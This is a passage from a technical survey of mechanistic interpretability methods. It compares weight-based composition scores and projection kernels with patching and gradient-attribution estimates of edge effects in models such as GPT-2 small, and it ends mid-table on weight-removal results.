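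For comparison with composition scores, the most natural choice is to hold the MLP layers and the gain fixed and recompute everything after the reader. Repeating a few dozen tests with the gain recomputed will show how much holding it fixed affects the results.

### One task or general text

Unlike a composition score, a patching result depends on the task used to measure it. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) found small circuits in GPT-2 small for several simple tasks. For most pairs of tasks, the two circuits shared only 5–15% of their combined edges. Even circuits for close variants of the same task shared only about 40%. An edge that has no effect on IOI may therefore be important for comparing dates or for subject-verb agreement.

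General text covers more of an edge's possible functions, but averaging can hide rare ones. If removing an edge raises the loss by 1 on one token in 1,000 and has no effect elsewhere, the average rise is only 0.001. Also reporting the average effect on the most affected 0.1% of tokens would reveal such an edge. The replacement can come from a randomly chosen passage, as in Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' study of induction.

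A reasonable compromise is to test the same edges on several tasks and on general text, and to name the dataset whenever calling an edge inert.

### Gradient approximations

Patching every edge between heads in GPT-2 small takes millions of runs. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) introduced in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimates every effect from two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts, or 600 passes for 200 pairs. For each edge it computes

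$$\sum_i (o_i' - o_i)^{\top}\, \nabla_{x_i^{b}} L$$

where $L$ is the output measure and the gradient is with respect to the reader's query, key or value input on the original prompt. The estimate assumes that the output changes in proportion to the patch.

That assumption fails badly when attention is saturated. Suppose a head splits its attention between two positions, the first scores 10 higher than the second, and a single edge supplies that entire difference. Removing the edge lowers the first position's attention weight from 0.99995 to 0.5. But the slope at the starting point is only 0.000045, so EAP predicts a drop of about 0.0005, a thousandth of the true value.

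Hanna and colleagues' version with integrated gradients, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several inputs between the replacement prompt and the original, obtained by blending their token embeddings. They recommend five steps, which makes it roughly five times as slow as EAP. If the lead grew evenly from 0 to 10 in the example, the estimates would be:

| Method | Estimated drop in attention weight |
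|---|---|
| Patching | 0.50 |
| EAP | 0.0005 |
| EAP-IG, leads of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 | 0.25 |
| EAP-IG, leads of 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 | 0.75 |

The two EAP-IG rows use formulas from different papers. Hanna and colleagues include the original prompt in the average but not the replacement, while *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) does the reverse. Both are far better than EAP here, but an error of 50% could easily move an edge across a threshold. Using more steps would reduce the error.

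EAP also can't use KL divergence. Before any patch, the divergence is at its minimum of zero, so every gradient is zero too. EAP-IG avoids this problem because the gradients at its blended inputs are nonzero.

Tests of gradient estimates against real patching give mixed results. On a task of completing Python documentation in a small model, Syed and colleagues found that EAP's estimates were only weakly related to the true effects ($R^2 = 0.27$) and about twice as large. Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG's scores correlated with real effects at above 0.8 on all six of their main tasks, higher than EAP's on each. On IOI, however, circuits chosen by real patching soon recovered more than 80% of the model's performance, while those from both gradient methods levelled off at about 60% when the methods used the logit difference.

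*AtP* (2024) reports that gradient methods can miss important components when attention is saturated or when positive and negative effects nearly cancel. To handle saturation, it recomputes the softmax exactly for queries and keys and uses gradients only after that point. To handle cancellation, it randomly drops parts of the backward pass. It also patches random subsets of the low-ranked components to estimate how large any effects it still misses could be.

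Gradient estimates are most useful for choosing which edges to patch. The edges actually patched should include those with the largest estimates, those with the highest composition scores and a random sample of the rest.

### Reporting inert and missed edges

An inert edge has a composition score above the threshold but a negligible effect. A missed edge has a score below the threshold but a large effect. Both definitions need stated numerical cutoffs for the effect. For example, on IOI, where the model's logit difference is 3.56, one might call an effect negligible below 0.5% of that difference (about 0.018) and large above 2% (about 0.071). Edges with effects between these cutoffs are weak and should be counted separately.

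Calling an edge inert also requires enough prompts. If its effect varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.3, the average over 200 pairs has a standard error of 0.021, which is larger than the 0.018 cutoff. A 95% confidence interval centered on zero would need about 1,100 pairs to fit within ±0.018. With fewer pairs, an average near zero can only be reported as "no effect detected".

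The following table is invented. It supposes 10,000 edges and, for simplicity, a single cutoff for the effect:

| Invented data | Large effect | Small effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High score | 20 | 380 | 400 |
| Low score | 80 | 9,520 | 9,600 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Among the high-scoring edges, 5% are important (the precision), and 80% of the important edges have low scores. Still, a high-scoring edge is five times as likely to be important as an edge chosen at random, since only 1% of all edges are important. These figures belong in a report, but overall accuracy does not, because the scores classify 95.4% of the edges correctly, while calling every edge unimportant would be right 99% of the time.

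Even the fivefold advantage could be misleading. Suppose that 1,000 of the edges join neighbouring layers, and that these include 300 of the high-scoring edges and 60 of the important ones. If scores and effects were unrelated within each group, the expected overlap would be

$$\frac{300 \times 60}{1{,}000} + \frac{100 \times 40}{9{,}000} \approx 18.4$$

The observed overlap is 20. Nearly all of the advantage arose because edges between neighbouring layers tended to have both high scores and large effects. Comparing only edges that span the same number of layers removes this confound.

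A stricter control matches each high-scoring edge with a random low-scoring edge that has the same writer, the same type of input and a reader in the same layer. Some heads have large outputs that affect almost everything after them, so without this control the scores could seem to predict which edges matter when they only identify those heads.

Rank correlation is worth reporting, but it can be misleading if it covers all edges, because most edges have almost no effect and their order is largely noise. Hanna and colleagues found that EAP matched the full ranking from real patching better than EAP-IG did, but EAP-IG agreed better on the top 50 or so edges and often produced better circuits. Precision among the top 50, 100 and 500 scores is more informative than correlation over all edges.

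Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, compared circuits from different versions of a model trained to write proofs. The circuits' top ten heads overlapped heavily when a fixed rule broke ties in the ranking, but much less when ties were broken at random. Overlap between groups of connections was sometimes close to a random baseline. Agreement on the important heads is therefore poor evidence of agreement on edges.

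Estimating how many important edges the scores miss requires testing low-scoring edges as well. Random sampling alone is inefficient. In the invented table, a random sample of 500 low-scoring edges would include about four important ones. If a sample of 300 included none, up to 1% of the 9,600 low-scoring edges could still be important, at 95% confidence. Sampling more heavily among edges with large gradient estimates helps, provided that the final count weights each edge by the inverse of its probability of being selected.

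### Backup heads and effects that don't add up

When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers in GPT-2 small, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backup name movers compensated. Heimersheim and Nanda cite another study's estimate that such compensation replaces about 70% of a lost contribution. At that rate, removing an edge that contributes 0.10 to the logit difference would lower it by only 0.03.

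Restoring a head's output can show a contribution that is missed when the output is only removed. To test this, researchers run the model on the replacement prompt and put back a single head's original output. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) compared the two tests for every head on 1,000 IOI prompts, using unrelated names as the replacement. Corrupting name mover 9.9 lowered the logit difference by 0.29, but restoring it in a corrupted run raised the difference by 2.58.

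Restoration can also miss heads that matter. Duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads had almost no effect when restored alone, because their signals are useful only if other heads are working too. Removal is therefore a better test than restoration when edges depend on one another, but a worse one when they can replace one another.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues call the gap between the two results an interaction, and prove that it is zero if the output changes linearly between the states involved. A smaller difference between the prompts also limits its size. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the two tests' rankings of heads correlated at 0.92 when the replacement only swapped names, and at 0.51 when it used unrelated names. The closer agreement doesn't make the swap a better test. Removal ranked none of the four induction heads in the top 26 with swapped names, but ranked one of them, head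 5.5, second with unrelated names.

Interactions also arise between components. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove a theorem that gives the effect of patching a set $C$ of components together. If $E$ is the fall in the output measure, then

$$E(C) = \sum_{M \in C} E(M) \;+ \sum_{T \subseteq C,\; |T| \ge 2} I(T)$$

where $I(T)$ is the interaction specific to the group $T$. For two components this is simply $E(A, B) = E(A) + E(B) + I(A, B)$. The interactions can be large:

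| Heads patched in GPT-2 small | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 26 heads of the IOI circuit | 4.75 |
| The other 118 heads | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

Patching every head does less damage than patching the circuit alone. The interaction between the circuit and the other heads is −2.52. The other heads help the model choose the right name while the circuit is intact, but push the model toward the wrong name once the circuit is corrupted.

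Patching the name movers changes the effect of some backup heads but not others. Patching head 10.2 lowers the logit difference by 0.05 in the intact model and by 0.31 after the name movers are patched. Head 11.2 changes from harmful to helpful when the name movers are patched. But heads 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10 have almost the same effect either way, so patching the name movers doesn't reveal every head in the backup class.

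Heads that work in series also interact. In all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and a duplicate-token, induction or previous-token head, patching one reduced the effect of patching the other. Adding up the separate effects of edges along a chain therefore counts some of the signal more than once.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured heads, but the theorem's algebra applies to any set of patches, including patches to edges. Testing every combination is impossible in practice, since even the 1,051 edges that Wang's procedure selects in GPT-2 small form 551,775 pairs. It is more practical to patch all the apparently inert edges at once. If the output changes substantially, some of them matter in combination, and patching progressively smaller groups can help locate them. If the output barely changes, the edges are probably inert together on that dataset, although opposite effects could still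 cancel. Patching a few random subsets would make cancellation easier to detect.

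## How head-level scores compare with known circuits

Most published tests of composition scores start from heads whose roles are already known and check whether high scores connect them. The scores identify the right previous-token head for induction, but they do poorly on indirect object identification. Almost none of these tests removes individual edges, so the tests are better evidence about which heads belong to the same circuit than about which edges a model uses.

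### Two-layer attention-only models

In the first comparison, Elhage and colleagues found high K-composition scores from a previous-token head to the induction heads in their two-layer model.

Yamagiwa and colleagues repeated the test on a public two-layer model with eight heads per layer. They chose the two first-layer heads that behave most like previous-token heads and the two second-layer heads that behave most like induction heads. They subtracted the average score of 64 pairs of random matrices from each composition score. Two key edges run from the previous-token heads to the top induction head. The composition score was high for one of these edges but low for the other, and many other pairs of heads also had noticeable scores. Their own measure, the projection kernel, was high for both edges and low for every other pair.

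Nobody removed either edge, so the low-scoring one may be unused. The heads' attention patterns show that both previous-token heads look one token back, but not that the induction head reads what both of them write. It is also unclear why the projection kernel gives the second induction head low values with both previous-token heads, since an induction head that works by key composition must get its information about previous tokens from somewhere.

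### The projection kernel

The projection kernel measures how much two subspaces overlap and ignores the gains. For a key edge, the columns of the writer's $W_O$ span one subspace and the rows of the reader's $W_K$ span the other. Let $U$ and $U'$ be matrices whose 64 columns are perpendicular unit vectors that span these two subspaces. Then

$$\mathrm{PK} = \|U^{\top}U'\|_F^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{64} \cos^2\theta_i$$

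The $\theta_i$ are the principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. Each later one is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to those already used. If every principal angle is 0° or 90°, PK is the number of dimensions the subspaces share. For two random subspaces in GPT-2 small, PK averages $64^2/768 \approx 5.3$, with a standard deviation of about 0.11.

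When all the gains within each head are equal, the projection kernel (PK) and the composition score $C$ rank edges identically, because $\mathrm{PK} = 4{,}096\,C^2$. Two heads that share exactly one direction have a PK of 1, far below chance, so the projection kernel would miss them as the composition score does.

The composition score and the projection kernel (PK) disagree when gains are unequal. In the earlier example, the two heads share only one direction, which holds half of each head's squared gain. The composition score is far above chance, but PK is only 1, less than a fifth of its chance level. The composition score is the better guide if real text uses that direction, and otherwise PK is, but we can't tell which from the weights alone.

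The projection kernel also leaves out the reading head's other attention matrix, so a key edge's score fully counts key directions that the head's queries never match. Wang used the whole QK matrix for this reason.

In GPT-2 small, the two measures mostly agree on ordinary pairs but differ on the highest-ranked ones. Yamagiwa and colleagues found rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.89 across all 9,504 pairs, but only −0.25 to 0.19 among pairs in the top 3% on either measure. Selection causes part of that drop, because a pair that enters the group through a high value on one measure will often have an ordinary value on the other. Even so, the top-ranked edges are very different depending on the measure.

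### Finding the IOI heads in GPT-2 small

Yamagiwa and colleagues then tested how well each measure identifies heads with known roles. They labelled 36 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small with classes from the IOI study, ranked all 9,504 pairs, and calculated precision and recall for the heads in the highest-ranked pairs. Precision is the share of those heads that have a label, and recall is the share of the 36 labelled heads that appear in those pairs. The area under the precision-recall curve summarizes the whole ranking.

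A random ranking gives an area of about 0.25. Every head belongs to the same number of pairs, 132, so each head in a randomly chosen pair has a $36/144$ chance of being labelled, at any point in the ranking. Average precision, a common formula for the area, gives 0.27 for a random order of 144 heads because it measures precision only where a labelled head has just appeared.

| Measure | Query | Key | Value | Average |
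|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Composition score | 0.227 | 0.352 | 0.215 | 0.265 |
| Composition score, simplified | 0.245 | 0.359 | 0.305 | 0.303 |
| Projection kernel | 0.446 | 0.451 | 0.289 | 0.395 |
| Linear CKA | 0.337 | 0.323 | 0.409 | 0.356 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.328 | 0.269 | 0.428 | 0.342 |

The simplified score uses the reader's $W_Q$, $W_K$ or $W_V$ and the writer's $W_O$ in place of the full QK and OV matrices. The last two rows list general measures of similarity between matrices. On average, the composition score does no better than chance. It is useful for keys, but slightly worse than chance for queries and values. The projection kernel does best for queries and keys, but not for values.

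These figures probably understate what the composition score can do. Yamagiwa and colleagues calculated it from the original weights, without folding in layer normalization. Folding leaves only one of the top 20 query edges in place, so it could change the query result considerably. They also ranked pairs at all distances together, and found that many of the highest-scoring pairs are far apart, such as value edges from layer 1 to layer 11. Ranking each edge against others that span the same number of layers would correct for this.

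Another problem is that 12 of the 36 labelled heads do not come from the IOI study. Yamagiwa and colleagues added them because of their attention on repeated random tokens. Induction heads 5.8 and 5.9 and duplicate-token head 0.10 are part of the published circuit but have no label, so a measure that finds them loses precision.

A more fundamental problem is that two heads can belong to known classes without having a causal edge between them. The 36 heads form 578 cross-layer pairs, most of which are not links in the circuit. A measure that ranked all 578 first would get full credit even if it put the wrong heads together, and it would lose credit for highly ranking a real edge to an unlabelled head that matters for some other task. Yamagiwa and colleagues acknowledge that the composition score may capture relationships that the IOI labels leave out.

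### Other models and missing links

The projection kernel also did better on average in BLOOM-560M and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, two models with different architectures. The labels came from the IOI circuits in *The Same But Different*.

| Model | Measure | Query | Key | Value | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-560M | Composition score | 0.151 | 0.157 | 0.114 | 0.141 |
| | Composition score, simplified | 0.266 | 0.261 | 0.145 | 0.224 |
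| | Projection kernel | 0.358 | 0.283 | 0.164 | 0.268 |
| Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct | Composition score | 0.140 | 0.275 | 0.156 | 0.190 |
| | Composition score, simplified | 0.152 | 0.379 | 0.135 | 0.222 |
| | Projection kernel | 0.247 | 0.369 | 0.137 | 0.251 |

The random value for each model is the share of its heads that have a label, so these areas can't be compared with those for GPT-2 small. The projection kernel has a smaller advantage in Qwen2, where the simplified score is slightly better for keys and the ordinary score is better for values. Groups of heads in Qwen2 share their key and value weights, so many edges have identical scores.

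In GPT-2 small, some of the edges with the highest projection kernels match the published circuit. S-inhibition head 8.10 connects to the queries of name mover 9.6 and two backup name movers, and previous-token head 4.11 connects to the keys of induction heads. Only one of the top 20 value edges joins two labelled heads, running from name mover 10.0 to backup name mover 11.3. Wang and colleagues used patching to find value edges into the S-inhibition heads, but none of those edges are in the top 20.

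Yamagiwa and colleagues also report that edges from duplicate-token and induction heads to the keys of S-inhibition heads fall outside the top 30. In the published circuit, the main effect is on the S-inhibition heads' values, but the keys may matter too. When Chen and colleagues traced credit into those keys on 100 prompts, duplicate-token heads had a median rank of 4 and induction heads 5, and the trace found each class more than 90% of the time. The trace measures credit, not the effect of removing the edge, so it doesn't prove that the projection kernel missed anything important.

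Ranking outside the top 30 is also weak evidence against an edge. The top 30 are 0.3% of the edges for one input, whereas Wang's selection procedure keeps 3.7%.

Many of the high-ranking edges lead into or out of head 4.7, which has no role in the IOI circuit. On repeated random text, an average of 36% of its attention goes from a token to itself. A head that copies a position's information back to the same position may add little, because later heads can read the original directly from the residual stream. Yamagiwa and colleagues leave open how much head 4.7 contributes beyond this copying. Its edges are good candidates for a patching test, which could show whether the head is a hub or its edges are inert.

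### Scoring single directions

Merullo and colleagues scored single directions and found IOI connections that whole-head scores had missed. When they applied this method to S-inhibition head 7.9, its connections to other heads in the circuit stood out more clearly than they had for the whole head. They recovered a large part of the IOI circuit from composition scores this way. In Pythia-160m, they similarly found that a single part of one inhibition head dominates the inhibition signal.

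They also changed the model's activations and weights along the directions they had identified, which often raised accuracy by more than 20% on a task that requires recalling an item from a list. This is stronger evidence than a match with head classes because it shows that the directions affect what the model does. But they chose these directions after studying a known mechanism, so the result doesn't show how often other high-scoring directions in the model would have any effect.

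Searching a whole model this way requires a much stricter threshold. Splitting every writer in GPT-2 small gives $28{,}512 \times 64 \approx 1.8$ million scores. If these were normally distributed, about 2,500 would be more than three standard deviations above the mean by chance, and about one in every two searches would produce a score more than five above. Real scores have more extreme values than a normal distribution, so the true numbers would be higher. Merullo and colleagues avoided most of this problem by starting from a head they already knew. They present the scores as a way of deciding where to look, and note that we can't yet determine a component's function from its weights alone.

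### The induction heads of GPT-2 small

Wang started from the scores instead of a known head, then looked for the induction circuit. A behavioral test, which measured attention on repeated random tokens, identified 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.2 and 7.10 as the model's five strongest induction heads. For each of them, the earlier head with the highest key-composition score was previous-token head 4.11. This is a clear success, since there were between 60 and 84 earlier heads in each case. Wang folded layer normalization into the weights and compared the scores of earlier heads that write into the same later head, which may explain why the scores look more useful here than in the tests by Yamagiwa and colleagues.

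Removing head 4.11, however, had almost no effect. Wang gave the model a block of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy, and measured how much lower the loss was on the copy than on the first block. The difference was 12.40 nats in the unmodified model. Replacing the output of head 4.11 with its average reduced the difference by only 1.9%, even though this disabled all five top-ranked key edges at once, along with everything else the head does. From this result alone, a researcher would probably conclude that those edges have no effect.

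Wang also removed larger groups of heads, drawn from a 30-head community that contains head 4.11 and all five induction heads. The controls were five random sets of heads with the same number in each layer:

| Heads removed | Number | Copying lost | Median of controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head 4.11 | 1 | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| The other 24 non-induction heads | 24 | 13.5% | 5.6% |
| Both of the above | 25 | 72.9% | 2.8% |
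| Five induction heads | 5 | 60.8% | 0.5% |
| Whole community | 30 | 94.7% | 1.9% |

The first three rows show that head 4.11 is important after all. Removing it from the intact model reduces copying by only 1.9%, but removing it after the other 24 heads reduces copying by another 59.4 percentage points, so some of those heads evidently make up for its loss. The effect of removing the 24 heads alone is harder to distinguish from that of removing random heads, since removing one of the five control sets reduced copying by 36.1%.

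The likeliest substitutes are other heads that attend to the previous token. In the measurements by Yamagiwa and colleagues, head 4.11 has a previous-token score of 0.988, but nine others score between 0.33 and 0.53. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) removed eight or nine previous-token heads together in each of three other models and measured how often the model's top prediction continued a repeated sequence correctly:

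| Model | Before removal | After removal | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 0.00% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.00% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 0.30% | 1.30% |

Only the Pythia result is convincing. Accuracy started very low in all three models. In OLMo, removing random heads changed accuracy more than removing the previous-token heads did. In OLMoE, removing random heads caused most of the drop that removing the previous-token heads did. The results fit the idea that previous-token heads can replace one another, but the experiment didn't test this in GPT-2 small or for particular edges.

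### Removing a community of heads

To find the community, Wang linked two heads whenever the selection procedure had kept at least one edge between them. The Louvain algorithm then looked for groups with many links inside them and few to other groups. It divided 133 of the 144 heads into five communities, and all ten runs, with different random starts, put the five induction heads together. If heads were assigned at random to communities of these sizes, the chance of the five landing together would be about one in 440. But the induction heads all have strong links to head 4.11, so their grouping partly restates the earlier result. Name movers 9.6 and 9.9 also joined them in every run, while name mover 10.0 never did.

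Removing the 30-head community eliminated 94.7% of copying and raised the loss on ordinary text by 0.51 nats. Wang repeated the experiment in five other models, with two kinds of control. The first had the same number of heads in each layer as the community, and the second had the same total number but used only heads outside the community. The controls for GPT-2 small are new random draws, so the first control differs slightly from the one above.

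| Model | Heads removed | Copying lost | Controls, same layers | Controls, outside community |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 of 144 | 94.7% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 of 384 | 93.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 of 720 | 108.5% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 of 144 | 101.3% | 97.1% | 63.5% |
| Pythia-160m | 25 of 144 | 86.2% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 of 1,024 | 97.1% | 90.5% | 2.9% |

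Values above 100% mean that the copied block became harder to predict than the first block. GPT-2 small and medium give the clearest results. GPT-Neo fails the test because removing random heads also destroys most of its copying, and Wang treats it as a caveat, not evidence. In Pythia-2.8B, the community contains more than half of the heads in 17 layers, so half of the heads in the same-layer control come from the community. The other control avoids this overlap but doesn't match the layers. The result is also weak evidence about where the copying mechanism is, because 43% of the model's heads were removed.

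These experiments test each community as a whole rather than its individual edges. Removing a head cuts every edge that leaves it, including edges to heads outside the community and to the MLP layers, so many of the high-scoring edges inside the community could be inert without changing the result. A direct test would cut only the selected edges between the community's heads and compare the damage with that from cutting an equal number of unselected edges between the same heads.

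*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares two ways of testing a circuit found by patching. One keeps only the edges in the circuit, while the other keeps every edge that leaves any component in it. The second method raised the circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A set of heads can therefore be enough to perform a task even when the listed edges between them are not.

Wang also used the scores to look for important directions in the residual stream. The method adds up how strongly all the heads, together with the embedding and output matrices, read from or write to each direction. It then takes the ten strongest directions and picks the two most closely tied to position. Deleting these two directions from the stream removed 92.3% of copying in GPT-2 small, compared with 0.2% for two random directions, and raised the loss on ordinary text by 1.6 nats. In three Pythia models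 it removed 86–96% of copying but raised the ordinary loss by 8 to 10 nats, which makes the effect on copying hard to interpret. Choosing the directions by position mattered, since deleting the two strongest directions overall in Pythia-160m removed only 46% of copying, compared with 95.8% for the chosen pair. For Pythia models, Wang had to estimate the positional directions from activations, so this version of the method isn't weight-only.

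### Induction heads in other models

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also supports the link between the scores and induction. It found stronger key composition in induction heads than in other heads in the same layers, so depth can't explain the difference. But this comparison doesn't show that removing a high-scoring edge would affect copying.

*Induction in Both Directions* (2026) analyses weights in six masked diffusion language models, which fill in hidden tokens using the text on both sides. Because the current token is hidden, an induction head can't use it to find an earlier copy. Instead, a head in layer 0 writes the identity of a neighbouring token at both the hidden position and the position to copy from, and the induction head matches the two. The match uses both query and key composition.

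The paper splits the attention score of each selected induction head into terms, as in the four-term split above. The term in which the layer-0 head supplies both the query and the key contributes 2.7 to 8.3, while every other term contributes less than 2.4. This result agrees with the paper's ablation experiments. It also shows a risk in scoring query and key edges separately, because the largest term in these models is the one in which the same head writes to both sides, and Wang leaves that term unscored.

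This analysis measures how strongly particular tokens match, so it doesn't directly test composition scores. Its measure keeps the sign and identity of what passes between the heads, and it starts from induction heads that the researchers had already selected. It still suggests that weights can agree well with interventions when the analysis includes the tokens that the heads are supposed to match.

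### Comparing scores with single pairs of heads

No published study seems to have patched every head-to-head edge in a language model and correlated the effects with composition scores, so there is no good estimate of how many high-scoring edges have no effect or how many important edges have low scores.

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) provides the closest comparison. It measures how well a small two-layer model performs with a single pair of heads, one from each layer, and presents the results beside the composition scores for the same pairs. The first measurement keeps the second-layer values at their original state, so that the first-layer head can affect performance only through the attention patterns. The second keeps the attention patterns at their original state and lets the values change.

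| Role of the first-layer head | Heads that mattered in the test | Clearest high scores |
|---|---|---|
| Forming attention patterns | 1, 2 and 5 | key edges from 2 to second-layer heads 1 and 3 |
| Supplying values | mainly 6 | value edge from 6 to second-layer head 3 |

The scores thus pointed to the most important head in each role. However, Singh and colleagues describe the scores as much noisier than the causal results. The key edges they single out all come from head 2, although heads 1 and 5 also strongly influenced attention. Some of the noise may arise because they calculated the scores from the second layer's key and value input matrices instead of the full QK and OV matrices.

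In another of their experiments, removing first-layer heads 1, 2 or 5 improved performance when the second layer's attention patterns were held fixed. These heads help determine where the second layer attends, but their outputs also seem to interfere with the values it copies. A high value score for one of these heads would not show whether the connection helped or hurt the model.

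## How large virtual weights compare with their measured effects

Without a full comparison between composition scores and measured effects, evidence about smaller connections is useful. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) expanded a one-layer model into hundreds of millions of virtual weights and estimated how much each one changes the model's output. The largest weights often did not have the largest effects, and some made the model's predictions worse.

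### A one-layer model as 331 million weights

The model has 2.9 million parameters. Its residual stream has 256 entries, and its single layer contains four attention heads and an MLP with 1,024 ReLU neurons. Turner and colleagues trained it on about 98 million tokens of English text and code, with a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. It has no biases. It also has no layer normalization, so what one component writes to the residual stream isn't rescaled by a varying factor before another component reads it.

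Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so Turner and colleagues replaced the MLP with a transcoder, a network that approximates the MLP's output using 4,096 sparsely active features. They added the transcoder's error back at every token so that the expanded model gives the same output as the original.

The expanded model has a separate weight for each pair of an input and an output. Its 5,120 inputs are the 4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions, and its outputs are the logits of the 4,096 possible next tokens.

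| Family | What each weight connects | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens → Logits | an input directly to a logit | 21.0 million |
| Tokens → Features | an input directly to a feature | 21.0 million |
| Features → Logits | a feature to a logit | 16.8 million |
| Tokens → OV → Logits | an input to a logit, through one head | 83.9 million |
| Tokens → OV → Features | an input to a feature, through one head | 83.9 million |
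| QK | a query input to a key input, in one head | 104.9 million |

There are about 331 million virtual weights, each a single entry in a product of the model's matrices. A composition score combines all the entries of such a product into one norm, whereas this study looks at them one at a time.

### Measuring what a weight does

Turner and colleagues distinguish a weight's effectiveness (how much it changes the output distribution) from its helpfulness (how much the loss rises without it).

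Suppose that removing a weight subtracts $a_k$ from the logit of each token $k$, and let $p_k$ be that token's probability beforehand. The new probabilities $p'_k$ are proportional to $p_k e^{-a_k}$, so the KL divergence between the two distributions is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p') = \sum_k p_k a_k + \log \sum_k p_k e^{-a_k} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{Var}_p(a)$$

The approximation keeps terms up to second order in $a$. Effectiveness is its average over about 537 million tokens of text:

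$$\text{fisher}(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}_p(a)\big], \qquad \operatorname{Var}_p(a) = \sum_k p_k a_k^2 - \Big(\sum_k p_k a_k\Big)^2$$

The variance weights each token's change by its probability, so raising the logit of a very unlikely next token adds almost nothing. Changing every logit by the same amount leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, and the variance is correctly zero. The name comes from the Fisher information matrix, $F = \operatorname{diag}(p) - pp^{\top}$, because the variance equals $a^{\top} F a$.

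A weight $w$ that leads from a source with activation $s$ to a single logit $j$ changes only that logit, by $sw$. The formula then becomes

$$\text{fisher}(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\, w^2\; \mathbb{E}\big[s^2\, p_j (1 - p_j)\big]$$

Only $w^2$ comes from the weight itself. The rest depends on how active the source is and how probable the target is at the time. In this invented example, both weights come from a token that makes up one in 1,000 tokens of text:

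| | $w$ | Probability of the target after the source | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight A | 2 | 0.00001 | $2 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| Weight B | 0.5 | 0.2 | $2 \times 10^{-5}$ |

Weight A is four times as large but has a thousandth of the effect.

Helpfulness has a sign. For a weight into a single logit, it is

$$\text{helpfulness}(w) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\log\!\big(1 - p_j(1 - e^{-sw})\big) + sw\,\mathbb{1}(j = t)\Big]$$

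where $t$ is the token that actually comes next. Removing a positive weight takes probability from token $j$ and gives it to the others, which lowers the loss whenever another token comes next. If $j$ comes next, the loss rises. With $p_j = 0.01$ and $sw = 1$, for example, removal lowers the loss by 0.006 in the first case and raises it by 0.994 in the second. The weight is therefore helpful if $j$ comes next more than about 0.6% of the time.

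Most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others, so it can take a great deal of text to tell even whether a weight helps or hurts on average. Weights that don't lead to a logit also have no formula for helpfulness that takes little compute. Turner and colleagues measured a random sample of 7,765 weights from the whole model over a billion tokens.

### Four examples

The model can complete "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after "IN", even though no single path through the model ranks "E" first. The direct path ranks "Mrs" first, the attention path "ely" and the MLP path "ATION". But all three give "E" a fairly high score, and it has the highest total.

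The largest direct weight from "IN" to a logit is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. By the formula above, such a weight can only raise the loss, but it raises it only slightly because other paths keep "utions" improbable. Its effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the most effective weights from "IN". When Turner and colleagues sorted the weights by effectiveness, "T" came first and "E" second, and the other top targets were also plausible upper-case endings.

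Among the direct weights from "IN" to logits, effectiveness varies by ten orders of magnitude. The median weight is about a third the size of the largest, but the median effectiveness is a ten-thousandth of the highest. Squaring the weights would account for only a ninefold difference. Since these weights all have the same source, most of the remaining difference must come from how probable each target is after "IN".

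For a Chinese-text feature, the largest weights are among the most helpful. They raise the logits of the Chinese full stop and of the bytes that begin Chinese characters, and the strongest negative weights lower those of Latin-script tokens such as "European". Sorting by effectiveness barely changes the list, so the raw weights alone would have been enough to interpret this feature correctly.

One feature responds to the ends of European words, mostly French ones, but its largest weights lead to Arabic-script tokens and are ineffective or harmful. Sorting by effectiveness moves those weights down. Some harmful weights stay in the upper part of the list because a weight can change the output considerably in the wrong direction.

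One feature is strongly active only on newline tokens, especially in repeated declarations in programming languages such as Java. Its largest positive direct weights come from positions in the text, but they are poor evidence that it detects position, because position also reaches the feature through attention and the two contributions nearly cancel. Together they supply at most about 30% of the input needed to activate the feature.

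The feature depends on attention to tokens that are common in code, such as "public". Spaces and other whitespace tokens receive about as much input from this attention as newlines do, but their strong negative direct weights keep the feature inactive. The newline token has a weak positive direct weight, so the input from attention is enough to activate the feature. The direct weights matter mainly because they prevent the feature from responding to the wrong tokens.

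The effectiveness ranking puts these inhibitory weights near the top because Turner and colleagues recompute each feature's activation without the weight, including cases where the feature would switch on. ERA would miss these cases because it counts only tokens on which the feature is active.

### Removing weights by effect and by size

To compare size with effect across the model, Turner and colleagues removed weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on text that they had not used for training or scoring:

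| Weights removed | Weights left | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.011 |
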